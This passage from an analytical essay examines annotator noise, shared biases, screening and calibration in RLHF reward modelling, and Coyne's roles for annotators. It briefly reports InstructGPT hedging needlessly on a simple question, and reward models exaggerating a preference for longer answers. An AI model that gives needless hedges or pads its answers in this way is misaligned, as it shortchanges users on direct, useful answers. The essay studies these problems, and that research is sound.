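Removing low-confidence labels loses more information because there are more of them. Researchers estimated that labels in the training data agreed with their own judgments about 73% of the time on average. If half the labels were above the confidence threshold and agreed 80% of the time, the other half must have agreed about 66% of the time. If agreement equals accuracy, 1,000 labels from the full set are equivalent to 1,000 × 0.46² = 212 error-free ones. The 500 confident labels alone are equivalent to 500 × 0.6² = 180.

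Random errors in the test labels shrink the measured difference in accuracy between reward models. If one model is truly 2 percentage points more accurate than another, the measured gap is 0.9 points when the test labels are 73% accurate and 1.2 points when they are 80% accurate. This is a good reason to choose between reward models using only high-confidence labels, as Stiennon and colleagues did.

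Experiments with artificial errors also suggest that reward models tolerate random noise well. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) trained reward models after replacing some of the labels in a public dataset with random ones. As the share of random labels rose, average accuracy on RewardBench, a test of reward models, fell gradually from 84% with no noise to 53%, near chance, when all the labels were random. Fully random labels correspond to a flip rate of 50%.

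Other projects do drop weak preferences. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) excluded comparisons whose average rating was near zero, for example because two annotators slightly preferred one response and a third slightly preferred the other. Dropping these loses less information, because several people had judged each comparison and together found no clear winner. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) supports treating strong and weak preferences differently. It found that in a later HelpSteer dataset, stronger preferences among some annotators better predicted another annotator's choice. The analysis used only comparisons on which the first group all favored the same response, so it doesn't cover the most disputed ones.

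### Errors that do not average out

All of this assumes that annotators make mistakes independently. Imagine two teams of annotators who each choose the better output 80% of the time. One team makes random errors. The other always chooses the longer output, which happens to be worse in 20% of comparisons. With enough data and a model that learns perfectly, the results would be:

| | Random errors | Shared habit |
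| --- | --- | --- |
| Two annotators choose the same output | 68% | 100% |
| Reward model predicts a held-out annotator | 80% | 100% |
| Reward model chooses the better output | 100% | 80% |

The team with the shared habit of favoring longer responses does better on both tests that use annotators' answers, but its reward model is worse. More labels would only reinforce that model's bias toward length. If the InstructGPT annotators had shared such a habit, it would have raised both cross-validation scores.

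*Diverging Preferences* (2024) sorted the causes of disagreement in preference datasets into four classes: unclear tasks, response style, refusals and annotation errors. It found that most disagreements didn't fit the assumption that they are noise. If some annotators like brief answers and others like thorough ones, collecting more labels measures how common each taste is, but not which answer would suit a particular user.

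A reward model can also exaggerate a habit of its annotators, such as a preference for longer summaries. Stiennon and colleagues asked annotators to improve summaries with small edits, then tested whether other people and the reward models preferred the edited versions. The larger reward model preferred them 82.8% of the time, close to the human rate of 84.1%. When the edit made the summary shorter, the model's rate fell to 62.6%, while the human rate fell only to 76.4%. The overall rates alone would not have revealed this bias toward length.

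Labels from a language model are likely to contain systematic errors. In *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on votes from Arena, a site where users compare chatbot answers. Adding 110,000 labels from Google's Gemini 3 Flash to 45,000 human ones produced a reward model no better than one trained on the human labels alone. If Gemini's errors had been mostly random and not too frequent, more than tripling the data should have helped.

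The same paper analyzes a simplified mathematical setting in which the labels are numbers and half of them are off by a small, consistent amount. Even with this little bias, a model that trains on all the labels and then on a few correct examples keeps some of the error, however many biased labels it has seen. Using the correct examples to decide which of the other labels to trust removes the error as the data grow. The proof assumes that the developer can find the best possible selection, which nobody can do exactly with a real dataset.

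### Weighting labels instead of removing them

Several recent methods keep weak labels but give them less weight. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) suggests doing this with labels from annotators who contradict themselves, because excluding those annotators can discard valid labels along with noisy ones.

The simplest way to find the weights is to estimate reliability and quality together. In *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, Shejole and Agarwal (2026) add a competence score for each worker to the Bradley–Terry model and report that their method withstands spammers and people who deliberately answer wrongly. In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) extend Dawid and Skene's method to preference labels that include ties, which can reveal annotators who call a tie to avoid a hard decision. They give a comparison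 more weight when reliable annotators agree on it. Among equally reliable annotators, a unanimous vote counts up to about twice as much as a three-to-two split.

Both methods learn mainly from agreement between annotators, so they would reward the team that always prefers longer outputs. Driss and colleagues instead use a small set of trusted comparisons. Their method estimates how slightly changing each training label's weight would affect the trained reward model's errors on the trusted set, then adjusts the weights and repeats.

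The trusted set for one experiment contained 6,796 comparisons in science, mathematics and coding, labeled by qualified annotators or checked automatically. The researchers tested the reward model on a separate set of the same size and measured its loss, which is lower for better predictions. Always predicting 50% gives a loss of 0.693. A reward model trained normally on about 155,000 Arena votes did only slightly better, at 0.663, while training with learned weights reduced the loss to 0.557. In a related comparison, weighting every label gave a loss of 0.578, and the best method of discarding some labels gave 0.619.

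The ordinary model never saw the trusted comparisons, so part of this gain comes from extra information. The researchers therefore tried adding trusted comparisons to the training data, and got the best results by using 250 of them to set the weights and the rest for training. Some of the researchers work for Arena. Most experiments used a small model with half a billion parameters, although the weights also helped models with up to 7 billion.

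*REALM* (2026) shows when modeling annotators individually helps. On text classification tasks, its method beat training on pooled labels by up to 7.7 points when annotators varied widely in quality. On one dataset, half the workers matched the gold labels barely more often than chance, but the method still produced a model with 93.5% accuracy, compared with 96.3% for a model trained on the gold labels. The advantage disappeared when annotators were about equally good. Screening and training make annotators more alike, so a developer who does both well should gain less from weighting annotators afterward.

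### The missing experiment

None of these studies shows how screening affects a reward model. To find out, a developer would train one reward model on labels from screened annotators and another on labels from unscreened ones, then test each against both groups' labels and an outside criterion.

1. Everyone who applies takes the screening test. The developer hires a random sample of those who pass and a random sample of all applicants, with the same training and pay for both groups.
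2. Both groups label the same comparisons, with the same number of labels per person.
3. The developer trains the same kind of reward model on each set of labels, with several random seeds. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) found that Bradley–Terry models did better than simpler classifiers when fewer than 10% of simulated labels were wrong, so a change of method could look like an effect of the annotators.
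4. Annotators from both groups who supplied no training labels judge a new set of comparisons. Both reward models predict their choices.
5. Both models also judge pairs whose better output doesn't depend on either group's opinion, such as code that passes or fails its tests.

Stiennon and colleagues made one set of pairs suitable for the last step by swapping the roles of the people in human-written summaries, so that the altered version was plainly false. Their reward models chose the original 92.9% and 97.2% of the time. Such pairs test only part of what makes an output good, so the developer would need several kinds of pairs.

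Invented figures show how the results could separate better judgment from a shared taste:

| What screening does | Reward model trained on | Accuracy on screened annotators | Accuracy on unscreened annotators | Accuracy on outside criterion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Removes careless people | Screened annotators | 76% | 69% | 82% |
| Removes careless people | Unscreened annotators | 72% | 67% | 78% |
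| Selects for a taste | Screened annotators | 76% | 68% | 80% |
| Selects for a taste | Unscreened annotators | 68% | 76% | 80% |

If screening removes careless people, the model trained on screened annotators does better on every test. It predicts unscreened annotators' labels better than the model trained on those labels, because it has learned the same standard with less noise. If screening selects for people with a particular taste, each model predicts its own group best and neither does better on the outside criterion. If screening does harm, the model trained on screened annotators predicts their labels well but scores lower on the outside criterion.

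The effect may be hard to detect. If the two reward models choose differently on 15% of test pairs, the developer needs about 740 pairs for an 80% chance of detecting a 4-point difference. But if screening only raises annotators' accuracy from 75% to 80% and all their errors are random, each label carries 44% more information. Based on the summarization project's figures, that would raise the reward model's accuracy by about 0.6 points, which would take about 33,000 pairs to detect. The developer could get the same improvement by buying 44% more labels from unscreened annotators, which might cost less than screening.

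Existing studies cover parts of the design. Driss and colleagues trained on crowd votes and tested on labels from qualified annotators, but did not train a matching model on qualified annotators' labels for the same outputs. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) trained reward models on one preference dataset and tested them on another. These models scored 5.22 points lower on average than models trained on the second dataset's labels, a bigger gap than the 2.8 points between InstructGPT's groups. The datasets differed in more than their annotators, so the 5.22-point gap can't be attributed to the annotators alone.

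MultiPref comes closest, because experts and crowdworkers judged the same 10,461 comparisons and the dataset keeps their labels separate. Anyone could train a reward model on each group's labels, about 21,000 per group, and test both on new pairs with checkable answers. Jha suspects that the two groups' disagreements would carry over to reward models but didn't test this. Even if the two reward models clearly differed, we couldn't tell whether the experts' specialist knowledge or their screening was responsible, because they had both.

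## Whether calibration measures quality or copies researcher taste

Agreement with researchers can rise because annotators have become better judges or because they have picked up the researchers' habits, and the agreement rate doesn't distinguish the two. How much this matters depends partly on what the annotators are for. It matters little to a developer that only wants its own judgments copied, but a developer that hopes to learn something from annotators may only get its own opinions back.

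### The case for a researcher standard

Researchers often know things about a project that annotators don't. Ouyang and colleagues point out that the InstructGPT annotators couldn't see the context in which people would read an output. For example, someone comparing two product descriptions might not know whether the customer wanted one for a website or a shelf label. Researchers who do know can put that information into the guidelines and the gold labels.

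Annotators without guidance also tend to reward what is easy to see. In OpenAI's 2019 project they favored copied sentences, and Anthropic's crowdworkers often preferred responses with broken links. If a developer sets no standard, annotators apply their own unwritten one.

In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) call the researcher-led approach prescriptive annotation. The developer chooses one view, writes it into guidelines and asks annotators to apply it regardless of their own views. When annotators disagree with each other, either someone has misapplied the guidelines or the guidelines need work. Descriptive annotation instead asks people for their own views and treats their differences as information.

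To compare the two, they randomly divided 60 annotators into three groups, which labeled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not:

| What annotators received | Agreement | Kappa |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A question about their personal feelings | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| A question about criteria for hate speech, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| The same question about criteria, with only a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

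One answer was much more common than the other, so chance alone would have produced about 67% agreement in the group that went by personal feeling. The group with the short definition did no better, and its members tended to disagree about the same posts. So people given a brief instruction such as "choose the more helpful response" are probably following their own views too. The experiment doesn't show that the detailed guidelines defined hate speech correctly.

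But outsiders can read a written rule and object to it, which Röttger and colleagues count as a major advantage of the prescriptive approach. Gold labels have less of this advantage, because a file of 500 comparisons that gives the researchers' choices without reasons is much harder to challenge than a page of guidelines.

Developers also publish little about the standard itself. Chalkidis found that all the developers he surveyed aimed for helpfulness, harmlessness and truthfulness, but that it was often unclear who had chosen these aims. He also found that developers rarely explained which aim should take priority when they conflict. Annotators face this question when one output is kinder and the other more accurate.

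### The case for independent judgment

Annotators who only reproduce what researchers would have chosen can't correct the researchers' mistakes. If an annotator and a researcher are equally accurate and make independent mistakes, the annotator is right in half of their disagreements. A developer who treats every disagreement as the annotator's error then throws away as many corrections as mistakes. Charney raised a similar objection to essay scoring. She thought training could produce agreement by making readers more superficial.

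InstructGPT may be an example of a researcher standard that went wrong. The researchers told annotators to reward humility about the limits of a model's knowledge. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, the finished model answered that there were too many unpredictable factors and listed several, although the pumpkin would probably explode. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that their instruction partly caused such hedging. An annotator who preferred a blunt answer might have warned them about the problem, but would have been wrong by the project's own standard.

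Careful annotators can still disagree on some questions. Röttger and colleagues cite research in which non-Black annotators were more likely than others to rate African American English as toxic. A researcher who sets a gold label for such a text has to take one side. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge a related problem with averaging annotators' preferences, since the developer may want to give a minority group's preferences more weight when a text mostly affects that group.

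Descriptive annotation would preserve these differences, but it is expensive. One study that Röttger and colleagues cite collected ratings from 641 people but covered only 15 examples. Even with 100 randomly chosen annotators, an estimate of an evenly split opinion would have a standard error of 5 percentage points, and most InstructGPT comparisons had a single annotator. Descriptive annotation also makes mistakes hard to find. If two people are told to follow their own views and choose different summaries, the developer can't easily tell whether one of them misread the text.

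Independent judgment is also worth less if the annotators already share the researchers' habits.

### Coyne's three roles for annotators

In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) argues that developers should first decide what role annotators have. He describes three roles, which we can illustrate by asking whether a chatbot should repeat an offensive word when a user asks for the lyrics of a popular song.

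- Extension. Annotators answer as the model's designers would if they had time to judge every case. If the designers disagree with an answer, they can simply overrule it.
- Evidence. Annotators tell the designers something they don't already know. This can be a fact, such as the correct dose of a drug, or public opinion, such as whether most people find the lyric offensive. Designers who ignore good evidence are being irrational.
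- Authority. Annotators decide the matter as representatives of the public. Their decision gives the developer a reason to act even if the developer thinks it is mistaken.

The last role is the hardest to defend, because taking an annotation job doesn't give anyone authority over a company. Coyne thinks a group of annotators can gain that authority, and work like a small legislature, if they are a random or representative sample of the population and the developer agrees to give their decisions weight. One objection is that the developer still writes the questions and pays the annotators. Coyne replies that governments also create independent agencies and then don't interfere with them. This shows that such an arrangement is possible, but he admits that developers seldom agree to it explicitly.

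The roles call for different ways of choosing and checking annotators:

| Role | Whom to select | Designers' gold labels | Agreement between annotators | Combining answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Extension | People likely to answer as the designers would | Appropriate | Useful | Usually a single answer, with disagreement treated as noise |
| Evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge | A sign that the project is really using extension | Useful | Usually a single answer |
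| Evidence about public opinion | A representative sample, or people who know the public's views well | Avoid | Avoid | Keep the share of people who gave each answer |
| Authority | A random, representative sample | Avoid | Avoid | Depends on what is fair, with majority rule as a starting point |

Gold labels can still help with facts if researchers have looked up the answers, because the labels then record more than the researchers' opinion.

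The advice to avoid agreement statistics follows from the purpose of a survey. If 60% of the public finds the lyric offensive, two randomly chosen people will agree only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²), so 52% agreement is the correct result. A developer who dismissed every annotator in the minority would raise agreement to 100% and wrongly conclude that the whole public was offended.

Coyne recommends splitting preference annotation into separate questions and choosing a role for each. He suggests extension for a chatbot's tone, where there is no correct answer and the company has a legitimate interest in how its product talks. He prefers evidence for factual accuracy and offensiveness, and authority for questions such as whether a model should discuss a disputed election. Extension also keeps responsibility for the result clearly with the developer.

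However, the developer eventually has to combine the answers. If one output is more accurate and the other has a better tone, someone must decide how much weight to give each quality. Coyne accepts this and replies that every project already makes such a choice, often without stating it, and that the three roles apply to it too. But many disputes between annotators are about these weights. The annotators who split four to three over the wedding-dress summaries might have agreed about which was more accurate and which more complete, and separate questions would not have settled which summary was better.

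### Coyne's three failures

Coyne describes three things that can go wrong when a project mixes these roles:

- Self-defeat means that parts of the process work against each other. A developer might recruit annotators to learn a community's standards and then remove those who disagree with the designers.
- Fragmentation means that unclear instructions leave annotators to choose their own roles. When a project asks them whether an output is harmless, one may apply company policy while another guesses what the public thinks. Coyne suggests that this may partly explain low agreement between annotators.
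- Misattribution means that a developer's public description doesn't match the process. If a company presents its annotators as independent but selects them for agreeing with its staff, it seems to share responsibility for the model's behavior while keeping control.

Evidence and authority can be combined, as they are in juries, whose verdicts people obey both because juries tend to find the truth and because jurors are randomly chosen. Authority is incompatible with extension, because selecting people for agreement removes the independence that authority requires. Extension usually conflicts with evidence too, but Coyne makes an exception when the designers themselves aim to follow an outside standard. If researchers want summaries to be accurate, annotators serve them best by checking the facts, even when the researchers would have missed a mistake. The developer should then choose people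 who are good at checking facts, whether or not they share the researchers' other preferences.

Coyne classifies InstructGPT as extension, mainly because Ouyang and colleagues wrote that "we are aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study". The screening test fits this description, since the researchers compared applicants' answers with their own. But Ouyang and colleagues also wrote that the model follows the preferences of the annotators and of OpenAI's customers, whose prompts made up most of the data. They said explicitly that they were not claiming any of these groups was the right source.

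The guidelines for the final evaluations were also less clear about the annotators' role than the screening test was. For borderline cases, the researchers told annotators to ask themselves which output they would rather receive from a customer assistant, and to use their best judgment. This encourages annotators to rely on their own preferences. Coyne's charge of fragmentation therefore seems fair, although there is no evidence on how individual annotators understood their role.

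Coyne's example of self-defeat in InstructGPT is less convincing. He thinks testing applicants on sensitive speech suggests the evidence role, which would conflict with extension. But the researchers scored those answers against their own labels, which is extension. Only the question about which groups' sensitive speech applicants could recognize suggests evidence, and Coyne's exception could cover it. The researchers may have wanted to catch text that would offend groups they knew little about, in which case it made sense to recruit people who knew those groups. The conflict then came from the 75% agreement cutoff, because an applicant who recognized a slur the researchers had missed would have lost a point.

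Coyne classifies the crowdworkers' judgments in Anthropic's 2022 project as evidence, since the researchers let the workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant and selected them by their conversations. This is plausible because the workers had written the requests themselves, so they were well placed to judge which response helped them more. Their judgments were weaker evidence about facts, which they rarely checked, and about public opinion, as roughly 20 people produced most of the data. Chalkidis reports that all the workers lived in the United States, 68% were white and more than 70% had a degree.

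The exception for nested aims applies here too. If Anthropic's researchers wanted the model to follow the workers' idea of helpfulness, then extending the researchers' preferences and collecting evidence about the workers' preferences would be the same process, and the choice of label would matter little.

Coyne also considers it self-defeating that, by his account, workers and researchers discussed hard cases in a Slack channel. Anthropic described the channel as a way to ensure fair pay and let workers report problems, so it may have had little influence on the workers' choices. A better example is that the team called its 63% agreement with crowdworkers poor. If the workers were supposed to supply independent evidence, their disagreement with the researchers wasn't necessarily a fault.

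The charge of misattribution applies somewhat more to Anthropic than to OpenAI. Chalkidis notes that Anthropic has described its work as alignment with "human values", although its researchers applied a framework developed within the company. At OpenAI, Ouyang and colleagues wrote that their model followed a specific group of people, not human values in general. But the Anthropic team also said that such choices shouldn't be left to researchers alone.

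### How agreement can rise without better judgment

Even a developer who has chosen the extension role usually wants outputs to be good, not just familiar. Calibration can fail to achieve this. In an invented example, a developer has 200 comparisons for which an outside check, such as an accurate record of the facts, identifies the better output. The longer output is better in half of them, but the researchers, who don't have the outside answers, tend to like longer outputs and choose them in 160.

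At first, the annotators have no preference about length and agree with the researchers 65% of the time. After training, they agree 80% of the time:

| Type of comparison | Number | Matched researchers before | Matched researchers after | Chose better output before | Chose better output after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Longer output is better, and researchers chose it | 100 | 70 | 90 | 70 | 90 |
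| Shorter output is better, but researchers chose the longer one | 60 | 25 | 40 | 35 | 20 |
| Shorter output is better, and researchers chose it | 40 | 35 | 30 | 35 | 30 |
| Total | 200 | 130 (65%) | 160 (80%) | 140 (70%) | 140 (70%) |

Training led the annotators to choose the longer output in 140 comparisons instead of 100. They gained 20 correct answers where the longer output was better and lost 20 where it was worse, so their accuracy didn't change. Yet they went from failing to passing the 75% cutoff for agreement with researchers that OpenAI used for InstructGPT.

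The problem shows up when comparisons where the better output is longer are scored separately from those where it is shorter. Before training, annotators were right 70% of the time in both cases. Afterwards they were right 90% of the time when the better output was longer and 50% of the time when it was shorter. The effect on live work therefore depends on how often the longer output is better. If it is better in only 30% of live comparisons, training has lowered accuracy from 70% to 62%. The share could easily fall that low late in a project, because a language model trained on these choices will learn to pad its answers.

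Checking accuracy against outside answers also takes more comparisons than checking agreement. With 200 fresh comparisons before training and 200 after, the rise in agreement from 65% to 80% is more than three times its standard error. But the standard error of the change in accuracy is about 4.6 points, so a developer couldn't tell a moderate improvement from none. About 1,050 comparisons in each round would reduce that error to 2 points.

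### Evidence from outside the project

Four kinds of evidence could show that calibrated annotators judge better, not just more like the researchers. Each has some precedent, but existing studies mostly tested the finished model or the standard, and did not compare annotators with and without calibration.

Verifiable answers are the easiest to collect. Driss and colleagues (2026) tested their label weights partly on automatically checked answers, but they didn't study screening or training. Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common falsehoods from people and models. On tasks that required using only the provided text, InstructGPT invented information 21% of the time, versus 41% for GPT-3. InstructGPT showed no significant improvement over GPT-3 on two tests of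 social bias.

These gains suggest the annotators taught the model more than the researchers' taste, but they don't show that selecting annotators for agreement was necessary. The larger models in Anthropic's 2022 project also improved on TruthfulQA after training on human feedback, although Anthropic hadn't filtered its crowdworkers by agreement. The projects used different models and training methods, so the comparison can't show which way of choosing annotators works better.

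Independent experts can judge qualities that have no simple answer key. Experts disagreed with crowdworkers in Jha's 2026 analysis and with each other in OpenAI's 2025 test of professional work, which shows why one group's agreement isn't enough. Neither project measured the effect of calibration. To measure that, a developer would need experts who hadn't written the gold labels. The 2026 mental-health study measured trainees' improvement against the gold labels themselves, so that improvement can't count as outside evidence.

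Later outcomes for users would be even more convincing. A developer could check whether people kept the code a model wrote, or had to ask the same question again. None of the preference projects described here tracked such outcomes. The nearest precedent is in writing assessment, where William L. Smith compared placement decisions with how students did in their courses. Developers would have to choose the outcome carefully. Ouyang and colleagues give the example of a customer who wants people to spend as long as possible on a platform, which may not be what those people want. A chatbot could increase that time by giving needlessly long answers.

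A different research team could also set the gold labels. The closest precedent is *ClinConsensus* (2026), in which two groups of physicians showed substantial but uneven agreement. The hate-speech experiment and Cotten's 2004 training on a partly invented standard suggest that people can adopt a new standard fairly quickly, so the choice of research team may matter a lot.

A preference project could measure this by having two teams write guidelines and label the same comparisons without consulting each other. The developer would then randomly assign recruits to one team for training and test everyone against both sets of labels. If recruits trained by the first team match its labels 80% of the time and the second team's labels 78% of the time, they have mostly learned something the teams share. If they match the second team's labels only 66% of the time, while recruits trained by that team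 match them 80% of the time, much of what each group learned was peculiar to its trainers. High agreement with both teams could still reflect a habit the teams have in common, so the second team should come from another organization or profession.

### Whose opinions trained models reflect

Researchers have also compared models' opinions with those of the public, which can show whether training has favored one group. In 2023, Santurkar and colleagues built a test called OpinionQA from the Pew Research Center's surveys of Americans. They compared the probability a model gives each answer with the share of people in various groups who chose it, and found that some models trained with human feedback leaned left.

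The usual score measures how far the model's answers would have to move along the scale to match a group's, with 1 meaning a perfect match. Suppose a question has four answers, from "very worried" to "not at all worried". The model always gives the first, while half the group gives the first and half the second. The model's answers have to move half a step on average, out of a possible three, so the score is 1 − 0.5/3, or about 0.83.

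*Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) reports that the OpinionQA answers of GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, scored 0.709 for similarity to Democrats and 0.662 for similarity to Republicans. The gap is in the same direction as the 2023 result, but it is small compared with the model's distance from either party, and it can't show that annotators caused the difference. In the same paper, models trained further on left-coded material about the economy or music also changed their answers on gun policy and sexual harassment, so data on one subject can shift a model's politics on quite different ones.

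Tests of reward models give more direct evidence about annotators, because reward models learn directly from annotators' comparisons. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, tested seven publicly available reward models by scoring every possible answer to 493 OpinionQA questions and converting the scores into probabilities. The models differed greatly in how well they matched the public overall, but the order of demographic groups, from best matched to worst, tended to be the same across models (mean rank correlation 0.67). Agreement on this order was highest for income groups (0.91) and almost absent for citizenship (0.05).

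People from the American South with less formal education matched the reward models best, and people with incomes below $30,000 also ranked well. Groups with more extreme political views ranked poorly. If the reward models had simply absorbed the opinions of highly educated AI researchers, the order should have been different.

The scoring method may explain part of this result. A reward model with no clear preference among the answers to a question will give them similar scores, and therefore similar probabilities. On a question with four answers, such a model scores 1 for a group that is evenly spread across them but only 0.5 for a group that unanimously chooses the first. Groups whose members disagree would then seem better represented than groups whose members agree. The seven models' training data also differed, so Elle's results can't separate the influence of annotators from that of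 the original language model.

Political opinions are a small part of what annotators judge. Annotators tagged about 8% of the prompts used to train InstructGPT's reward model as asking for opinions, and about 1% as asking for a moral judgment. A preference for long answers or cautious wording can affect almost every comparison, and a survey about gun policy wouldn't detect it. A developer could test whether calibration passes on either kind of preference by extending the experiment proposed earlier, which trains one reward model on screened annotators' judgments and another on unscreened annotators' judgments. The developer would give both models and the researchers the same survey and length tests. If selecting for agreement copies taste, the model trained on screened annotators should be closer to the researchers on both.
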